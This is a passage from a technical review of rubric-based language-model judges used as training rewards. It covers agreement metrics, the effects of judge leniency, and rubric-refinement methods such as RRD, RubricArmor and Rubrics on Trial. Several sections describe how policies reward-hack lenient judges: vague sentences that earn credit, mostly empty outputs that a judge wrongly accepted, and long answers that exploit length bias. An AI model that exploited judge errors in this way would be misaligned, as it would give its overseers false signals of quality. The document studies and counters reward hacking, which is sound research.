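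**Krippendorff's alpha** handles any number of raters and allows for missing verdicts:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the raters' verdicts together. In the example, the pool contains 180 verdicts of "met" and 20 of "not met", so $D_e$ is about 0.18 and alpha is about −0.11. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable and can't show which one is wrong. When all the raters are language models, a high alpha may only mean that they make the same errors.

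**Pairwise preference accuracy** is the share of response pairs in which the judge prefers the same response as people do. Gunjal and colleagues used this kind of measure when they tested whether judges scored an approved answer above a damaged copy. It is relevant to GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt, but it ignores the size of the gap between scores, which GRPO uses. Accuracy also rises when the pairs are easy to judge.

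Pairwise accuracy can look even better for comparisons between whole models. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, the judge ranked pairs of models in the same order as legal experts 90% of the time, but agreed with the experts on individual criteria only 79.4% of the time. Errors partly cancel when a ranking averages over 50 questions, but a training reward averages over only one rubric.

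This table compares the example judge with two others. For the second and third judges, the responses truly meet 50 of the 100 criteria.

| Measure | Marks everything as met | 20 false credits | 20 false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Share of unmet criteria that receive credit | 100% | 40% | 0% |
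| Share of met criteria that the judge rejects | 0% | 0% | 40% |

### Why false credits and false rejections differ in training

The second and third judges score the same on all four standard measures, but they would train different policies. If a judge rejects a sentence that meets a criterion, the policy misses a reward. This slows learning and may push the policy towards a narrow style, but the policy can still earn the reward by making the same point in words the judge accepts. If a judge accepts a vague sentence that doesn't meet the criterion, the policy is rewarded anyway, and training makes such sentences more common. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed. For criteria with negative points, the more harmful error is to miss a fault that is present, because the policy then avoids the penalty.

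Studies of exact checking show this process more clearly because the researchers know the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the responses that trigger it. In one experiment it covers, the policy found outputs that a judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs.

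The number of false credits at the start can affect the outcome of training but doesn't determine it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, training raised the acceptance rate while true correctness fell. When a tenth were wrong, both rose throughout the recorded period. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers only on one side of the correct value. It made fewer errors at the start than a verifier that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse policies, apparently because its errors were all in the same direction.

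A test of a training judge should therefore report how often the judge marks unmet criteria as met. HealthBench's data are least reliable for measuring this. Physicians marked the criterion as "not met" in 23% of their verdicts, and about 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed. These rates imply that when one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time. The dataset's responses are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

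### Recent results

Hisada and colleagues tested judges on 997 conversation-specific criteria. Two physicians graded each response, and a group that included physicians resolved their disagreements. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the nine judge settings, had a macro-F1 of 0.851 against the resolved labels. The two physicians' original verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898, but these scores are inflated because the labels came partly from those verdicts.

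Zheng and colleagues compared judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 criteria. Macro-F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772 across the 11 models whose responses they graded, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 against the physicians. GPT-5.1 was much stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on physicians' verdicts reached 0.826.

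For Chen and colleagues' legal benchmark, three experts graded responses from six models to 50 questions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 664 criteria for maths solutions. The solutions came from different stages of training, which makes the test more relevant to a reward than one on a fixed dataset. But two of the researchers supplied the human verdicts, and the rubrics checked steps in problems with known answers, which should make agreement easier than in law or medicine.

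| Study | Judge | Sample | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 29,511 cases | – | – | 0.709 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 997 criteria | – | 0.70 | 0.851 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 82,500 criteria | – | – | 0.759 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 300 responses | 79.4% | 0.589 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 664 criteria | 89.3% | 0.76 | – |

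These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks, the reference labels and the balance of verdicts all differ. They also describe single criteria, while a policy receives a score for the whole response. In the Japanese study, the best judge's scores for whole responses differed from the reference scores by 0.144 on average, on a scale where a perfect response gets 1. Two physicians differed from each other by 0.235. GRPO removes any error shared by every response in a group, but errors that vary between responses change their advantages.

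Having a judge grade the same solutions repeatedly measures its consistency rather than its agreement with people. When Xie and colleagues had a judge grade ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed with one another 98.3% of the time. Its disagreements with people were therefore mostly stable, and a policy can learn to exploit a stable error more easily than a random one.

Many judges share some stable errors, such as biases towards long responses, their own writing and options in certain positions. Judging one response at a time removes bias from the order of two responses, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, also shuffles the options within a criterion. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a policy can always write more. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the paper's judge, Gemini-3-Flash, labelled response length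 correctly 81% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the overlong responses, compared with 70% of those that were too short.

The same judge's scores were 0.17 too high on average. In the Japanese study, which included a newer Gemini model, scores were too low in all nine settings. Leniency therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

### Grading a whole rubric in one call

HealthBench calls its judge separately for each criterion, although putting the whole rubric into one call would be cheaper. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single call affects a judge's verdicts. The study used 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Six judges first checked each rule in a separate call.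 They then checked all 57 in one call, giving a verdict on each rule and on the list as a whole.

The judges found fewer violations when they checked all 57 rules together than when they checked each rule alone. Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, and almost all of these changes were towards fewer violations. In one case Liao and colleagues report, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI model said yes. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57.

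The researchers also measured multi-rule inconsistency, which is how often a judge passed the whole list after finding a violation of one rule when checking that rule in a separate call. It rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because one violation is enough to fail the list. If each separate call had a 2% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur in 4% of exchanges with two rules and 68% with 57. This doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules, which the researchers measured by comparing verdicts on the same rule.

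The result suggests that grading all of a rubric's criteria in one call will lead the judge to credit more criteria that a response doesn't meet. If the judge became equally lenient towards every response, GRPO would subtract most of the effect. But if it overlooks the omissions that separate a weak response from a good one, the two will receive similar rewards. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts for comparison, so some of the verdicts from separate calls may have been too strict. They cite an earlier study by Pan and colleagues in which separate calls gave better results for rubrics.

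Checking a whole rubric in one call may be much less of a problem when the rubric is short. Xie and colleagues' judge reached 89.3% agreement this way, on rubrics of at most eight items. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from a judge that read the whole rubric at once, so some leniency doesn't necessarily prevent successful training.

Liao and colleagues found that requiring a judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, within the same call, did not reliably reduce inconsistency, which fell for three judges and rose for two. They got better results by using GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list matched its earlier separate verdicts. This reduced inconsistency on new exchanges from 70.9% to 37.5%. They did not test whether the more consistent judge would train a better policy.

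Rewriting the rules also helped, even with the same judge. The researchers had a language model revise the list to remove ambiguities, and the two best revisions added statements about which rules take precedence and when exceptions apply. With these revisions, 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent. A rubric writer could do the same by stating, for example, that a missing emergency instruction outweighs any gain in brevity.

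## Refining a rubric before training by splitting and filtering its criteria

Liao and colleagues made judges more consistent by rewording their rules, but rewording isn't enough if the rubric has the wrong criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o chose between pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions where one response is correct and the other is not. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone.

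According to researchers at Meta, rubrics are weakened by criteria that nearly every response meets, that favour the worse response or that repeat one another. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), revises each prompt's rubric before training and then leaves it fixed, unlike systems that keep revising it as the policy learns.

### One criterion's path through the loop

One example is a request for an email that sells website-speed services to online shops. The user wants the email to be as short as possible and to focus on the money the shops would make. GPT-4o reads this prompt and eight sample responses, four of its own and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts seven criteria. One criterion is that the email includes a concrete benefit tied to money or revenue.

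A judge then checks each criterion against the eight samples. If more than two samples meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and has GPT-4o split it. Suppose seven of the eight emails mention revenue. (These counts are invented, because Shen and colleagues publish the rubric before and after the loop but not the steps between.) GPT-4o receives the criterion, the emails that met it and the rest of the rubric, and proposes exactly two narrower criteria. Several criteria in the final rubric could have come from the revenue criterion: that the email links faster loading to higher sales, that it warns of sales lost with every second of delay, and that it puts a dollar figure on the gain.

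The judge checks the new criteria against the same eight emails. If five emails meet the criterion of linking speed to sales, RRD splits it again. It keeps the criterion of giving a dollar figure if only one email meets it. RRD would also keep a criterion that no email meets, although that criterion doesn't help tell the emails apart.

RRD also passes new criteria through two filters. The first discards any criterion that favours a response from Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The second uses a language model to discard any criterion if an existing one covers about 70% of its meaning or demands the opposite. The loop ends once the filters have rejected a set number of proposals (15 in the main experiments). On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

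The email's final rubric has 30 criteria and has drifted from the request. The first draft limited the email to 100 words and discouraged technical detail. The final version has only a vague criterion about concise language, and it rewards naming techniques such as caching. Two of its criteria reward almost the same remark about search rankings. A three-line email, which is roughly what the user wanted, would fail most of the list. In another example, about Greek influence on science, the draft rewarded not attributing peer review to the Greeks, but the final rubric rewards tracing peer review to Greek dialectic. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that too much splitting can produce criteria that reflect quirks of the samples. They also warn that the direction filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution.

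### Weighting criteria that overlap

The last step is to set the weights. Criteria that tend to pass or fail together count the same quality more than once, and Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the judge's error rate that includes this cost. They treat each criterion as a vote for one of two responses. Let $\mu_k$ be how strongly the votes of criterion $k$ favour the better response on average, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the votes' errors. With weights $w$, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is at most

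$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

In a simple case, all criteria have equal weights, and each $\mu_k$ equals the standard deviation of that criterion's errors. If the errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 3% to less than 0.01%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the bound falls only from 29% to 22%. Splitting therefore helps much less when the new criteria overlap.

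The bound is lowest when the weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but estimating $\mu$ requires labelled preferences. RRD instead sets

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. These "whitened" weights depend only on how the criteria's scores vary together, which unlabelled responses can show. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The weights are then in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1, so the overlapping pair counts 1.5 times as much as the third criterion, compared with twice as much under equal weights. If all three were equally informative, the best weights would make the pair count 1.1 times as much. RRD thus removes a little over half of the double counting.

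### How well the refined rubrics pick the better response

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 10,200 from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which records the preferences of people using a public chatbot comparison site. In each column below, the same model wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
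|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and samples | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.7 points is the difference between the top and bottom figures in the first column. Showing GPT-4o the sample responses accounts for 11.2 of those points, the loop for 3.2 and the weights for 3.3. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the benchmark alone is weak evidence for the loop. PPE is much better evidence because it has about 30 times as many pairs. On PPE, rubrics written in one attempt made GPT-4o less accurate than no rubric. The loop added 6.5 points and the weights another 2.5.

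Accuracies below 50% may mean that ties counted as errors. If so, part of RRD's gain comes simply from having more criteria, which makes ties rarer.

The choice of samples mattered more than the loop. When all eight samples came from GPT-4o, RRD's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons better than GPT-4o, so its responses may have supplied the rubrics with correct answers that GPT-4o could not have worked out itself. This would also be useful in training, but it is a different benefit from splitting criteria well.

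RRD performed less well when other researchers tested it. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from the paper because its code was not public. They used the 1,147 response pairs in *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes human-written rubrics and whose pairs often have surface features that mislead judges. RRD scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics that the judge wrote in one attempt and far below the 83.1% for human-written ones. It also needed 273,232 judge verdicts to build the rubrics, or about 238 per prompt. The rebuilt version may not match the original, since its rubrics averaged only 10.4 criteria.

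*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which share a lead author, tested RRD with equal weights on nine sets of response pairs. RRD beat rubrics written in one attempt by an average of 2.0 points in *Rubric Armor* and 0.5 in *Rubrics on Trial*. It did much better on JudgeBench's reasoning questions but scored 9.0 and 9.7 points lower on safety questions. The losses fit Shen and colleagues' warning about caution, because a good response to a dangerous request may be a short refusal, which meets few detailed criteria. The researchers behind all three outside tests were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune RRD well.

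### How much of the training gain is independent

Shen and colleagues trained models on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, graded the rollouts. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. With RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose by only 10–20% with earlier kinds of rubric, including those from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), described below.

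That difference in reward gains is not independent evidence that one policy writes better responses, because each policy's reward comes from its own rubrics and the judge it trains against. RRD also splits the criteria that most samples meet, so an untrained policy probably starts with a low score and has more room to improve. A rise from 0.25 to 0.65 is a gain of 160%, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 on an easier rubric is a gain of 14%.

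BiGGen Bench and HealthBench-Hard give a fairer comparison because other people wrote their criteria. BiGGen Bench tests general abilities such as planning and reasoning, with criteria for each prompt. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen | Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
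| Before training | 77.9% | 55.9% | 67.0% | 37.1% |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| Rubrics written from prompt and samples | 79.2% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 47.2% |
| Rubrics of Zhang and colleagues | 78.6% | 58.7% | 67.3% | 47.5% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% | 49.3% |

Qwen3-4B, whose reward more than doubled, gained 4.9 points on BiGGen Bench and 5.8 on HealthBench-Hard. RRD beat the best of the earlier rubrics by 3.6 points on BiGGen Bench and 2.4 on HealthBench-Hard for Qwen3-4B, and by 3.8 and 1.8 for Llama. On HealthBench-Hard, the simpler rubrics also produced most of Llama's improvement. RRD had the highest overall score in every column, so it probably helps, but by a few points rather than the large multiples in the training curves.

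Even these scores may not be fully independent, because Shen and colleagues don't name the model that graded the benchmarks. If it was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model judged the policies in both training and testing, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The grader also seems to have been lenient. It gave Qwen3-4B 59.7% for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard before any training. Yang and colleagues report 31.8% for the same model in the RubricArmor experiments, where GPT-4.1 was the grader, even though they raised negative scores to zero.

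### Why errors among high-scoring responses matter most

RRD splits a criterion when several strong responses meet it. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and two American universities, had already given a theoretical reason for concentrating on strong responses. Their argument starts from training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The policy that best balances the reward $r$ against this penalty is

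$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so the responses with the highest rewards soon dominate.

To measure the effect of errors, the researchers assume that the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also assume that the proxy reward has the same spread but may rank the responses in a different order. Every such proxy moves the policy the same KL distance. The trained policy's expected quality is then

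$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with proxy score $u$. With $\beta=0.1$, the tenth of responses with the highest proxy scores receives 63% of the trained policy's probability. A perfect proxy gives an expected quality of 0.90. A proxy that reverses the order of the bottom half gives 0.898, but one that reverses the top half gives only 0.60. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks just the top 10% correctly can come close to the best possible result at moderate KL distances.

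The theorem doesn't cover some common ways that rubrics fail. It assumes that responses of equal quality always receive equal scores, which isn't true of a judge that favours long answers. It also excludes ties, although two strong responses often meet all the same criteria.

### Refining a rubric with two excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues' procedure addresses ties between responses' scores. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt, and a judge uses it to score a pool of responses from stronger models. GPT-4.1 then sees the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric to separate them. The scoring and revision are repeated with the new rubric.

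In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a history of pain near the inner corner of her eye. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response did so, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. This distinction is sensible, but the procedure doesn't check for that. GPT-4.1's instructions don't identify the better response, so it could equally build a criterion from a harmless difference.

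The training experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The researchers varied how many pairs they used to refine each rubric and which models wrote the pairs. The table gives scores out of 100 on HealthBench and on PRBench-Finance, which uses criteria written by finance experts. It also gives the rate at which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's medical answers to those of Qwen3-8B.

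| Rubric | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30.0 | 26.9 | 21.7% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model | 29.1 | 26.9 | 22.4% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6 | 28.4 | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 | 29.6 | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 35.1 | 30.2 | 34.4% |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, following Gao and colleagues' design, in which one model defines quality. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores are better evidence of quality, and they improve in nearly the same order as the win rates, by 5.1 points on HealthBench and about 3 on PRBench-Finance.

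A conventional reward model did not benefit from strong responses in the same way. When the researchers trained one on pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy scored 28.0 on HealthBench, compared with 30.4 when the pairs came from the starting policy.

The rubrics' accuracy supports the theory only roughly. On pairs of stronger responses, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% after refinement with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while on weaker responses it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties counted as errors, so some of the gain on stronger responses may come from breaking ties. The rubrics refined with 16 models produced the best policies but were slightly less accurate on strong responses, at 47.9%, a difference within sampling error.

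Refinement also delayed overoptimisation. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark scores. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

### Checking whether a new criterion is needed

Both methods add a criterion because it distinguishes between good responses, without testing whether meeting it makes a response better. Rubrics on Trial adds this test. A language model writes a response that meets the proposed criterion, then edits it to violate that criterion while still meeting the rest of the rubric. This comparison favours the criterion, because cutting something out of a finished response usually damages it. The model therefore also writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, then edits that response to meet it.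 The criterion enters the rubric only if a judge prefers the compliant version in both pairs.

For example, a proposed criterion for a question about prime numbers might require two separate reasoning steps. Removing both steps from a response makes it worse because only the answer is left, so the criterion passes the first comparison. But if a response already justifies the answer correctly in one step, adding a second doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails.

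In Yang and colleagues' tests on nine sets of response pairs, Rubrics on Trial averaged 79.2%, compared with 76.0% for Chasing the Tail and 71.6% for RRD with equal weights. Its average fell to 76.1% without the second comparison, which checks for unnecessary criteria, so that check accounts for much of its lead.

### Searching for bad answers that score well

Zhang and colleagues' theorem also supports a different kind of refinement, because it weights each error by the response's proxy score, whatever the response's true quality. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, reversing the order within the top tenth of responses lowers expected quality only from 0.90 to 0.89, but swapping the scores of the worst and best tenths lowers it to 0.33. Giving a bad response a high score therefore does far more damage than ranking two excellent ones in the wrong order.

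RubricArmor searches for such responses before training. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the user's task, and describes the flaw. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The attack succeeds if the judge awards full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw exists and seriously harms the response. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

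The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average on JudgeBench, but accuracy on the nine sets rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail. The full gain required the attacker to write deliberately flawed responses. Accuracy reached 71.7% when it only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws.

The search counts an attack only if it earns full marks, so it misses flawed responses that score lower. Under GRPO, one that meets 80% of the criteria can still receive a positive advantage if the others in its group meet fewer.

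Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by training three small Qwen policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and had GPT-4.1 grade the results. RubricArmor produced the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. On BiGGen Bench it beat Chasing the Tail by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The largest improvement over an untrained policy was on AlpacaEval, where RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for Chasing the Tail. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chasing the Tail had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower length-adjusted one (31.9% against 33.6%), which suggests that longer answers raised its raw win rate.

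RubricArmor also had the highest average on HealthBench-Hard for all three policies, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The researchers treat these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track a reference judge's score through training, as Gao and colleagues did, so it is unknown whether the repaired rubrics delay the point where quality starts to fall.

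## Refining a rubric without human labels and with expert writing

Most of the refinement methods in the previous section relied on language models to decide whether a criterion was good. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for other evidence, one in disagreement among judges and the other in published writing by experts. Disagreement helped locate unclear wording, but it couldn't show which meaning people had intended.

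### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If several judges grade the same responses and disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Rewriting the criterion would be cheap because it needs no human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and two small models from OpenAI and Google.

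Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the editor. It first split the longer rubrics into parts, which brought the total to 75 clauses. The judges gave a verdict and a short reason for each clause on a development sample, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. For each quality that a rubric measured, they selected the most disputed clauses, up to five or half of the clauses, whichever was fewer. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the responses the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also received examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, under the same instructions.

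The test data were 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 cases from HealthBench's meta-evaluation and 360 chatbot replies from USR Topical-Chat, all already rated by people. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before collecting any results. The two main ones were that rewriting would make the judges agree more with one another and that it would make them agree more with people. They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha and counted a change only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using macro-F1 on HealthBench and rank correlations on the other two datasets. The table gives the changes with 95% confidence intervals.

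| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

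On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. The control rules out the possibility that any rewriting would have had this effect. The other two datasets showed no effect by the researchers' standard, and the apparent drop in agreement with humans on HealthBench was not significant after they corrected for running nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the editor changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the graded cases.

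Rewriting disputed clauses gave slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting random ones on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance. The study shows that consensus can rise without a matching gain in agreement with people. It can't establish that the gain is zero, because the SummEval interval includes a small gain.

### Why judges can agree more without getting closer to people

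Suppose a criterion says that a response should tell the patient when to seek further help. Of 100 responses, 40 name a specific warning sign, 30 say only "if it gets worse", and 30 say nothing about it. The physicians who wrote the criterion meant a specific sign, so they accept only the first 40. Each judge grades the 70 clear cases correctly but accepts each vague response independently with probability 1/2. On average, two judges then agree with each other on 70 + 15 = 85 responses, and each judge also agrees with the physicians on 85.

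An editor could settle the ambiguity by writing that any advice about returning counts. All the judges would then agree on all 100 responses, but they would match the physicians on only 70. If the editor required a specific sign instead, the judges would match the physicians on all 100. The judges' disagreement doesn't show which reading matches the physicians', so an editor without human labels has to guess. If it chooses each reading half the time, agreement among judges rises from 85 to 100, while average agreement with the physicians stays at 85.

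A panel can correct random errors but not shared ones. If five judges each make independent errors on 20% of responses, any two of them agree only 68% of the time, but their majority verdict is wrong in just 5.8% of cases. If they all make the same errors, they always agree, and the majority is wrong in 20% of cases. Han and Kim found a shared error while checking their judges. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not request more information from the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such requests, although Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response failed.

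*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gap between judges and people comes from shared errors. In the main comparison, three people and five language models rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used three rubrics. The task quality rubric covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers class the other two, on acceptable language and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

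| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, yet they agreed with people much less. A standard correction separates this gap from random disagreement. Let $r_{JJ}$, $r_{HH}$ and $r_{JH}$ be the correlations between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person. If the random errors are independent, the average of very many such judges would correlate with the average of very many such people at

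$$\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}}$$

This comes to 0.83 for task quality, 0.58 for acceptable language and 0.67 for hallucinations. Even an unlimited panel of judges would therefore rank answers rather differently from people on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that combining judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared view than to the human view.

The contrast between verifiable and subjective tasks rests on a single verifiable rubric. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4, were also old by 2026, and newer ones may do better in these languages. The study does show how a common mistake, comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings, can make the judge seem better than human raters. If the researchers had done this with all three people, the correlation for task quality would have risen from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between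 two people, but only because an average is less noisy than one person's rating.

### Removing unclear criteria instead of rewriting them

CalibratedRubric, a method that Mengting Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, appears to contradict this result. It also uses only agreement among judges, but it raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench dataset. According to Han and Kim, the difference is that CalibratedRubric removes the criteria on which judges disagree instead of rewriting them.

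Removing a criterion doesn't require guessing what it meant. In the example above, removal would take the coin-toss verdicts on 30 responses out of the total score and leave the clearer criteria to decide it. It would also discard the correct verdicts on the other 70 responses, so it helps only if the noise outweighs that information. Removal might also delete a very important criterion that is hard to judge, such as whether a reply is kind, and the filter would keep a criterion that all the judges misread in the same way. The two results are therefore compatible, although no experiment has compared removal with rewriting on the same data.

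*RAR^2* (2026) applies a similar filter during training. For each criterion, it estimates the probability that real differences among the policy's current responses are larger than the noise in the judge's verdicts, and drops the criterion if that probability is too low. The paper reports more than 95% agreement between the resulting training signal and human experts. This filter also misses a judge's consistent errors, because they look like real differences between responses.

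### Repairing a rubric with human preferences

A modest amount of human data can supply information that an editor would otherwise have to guess. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one. Its rubrics are general criteria that apply to many prompts, like a constitution.

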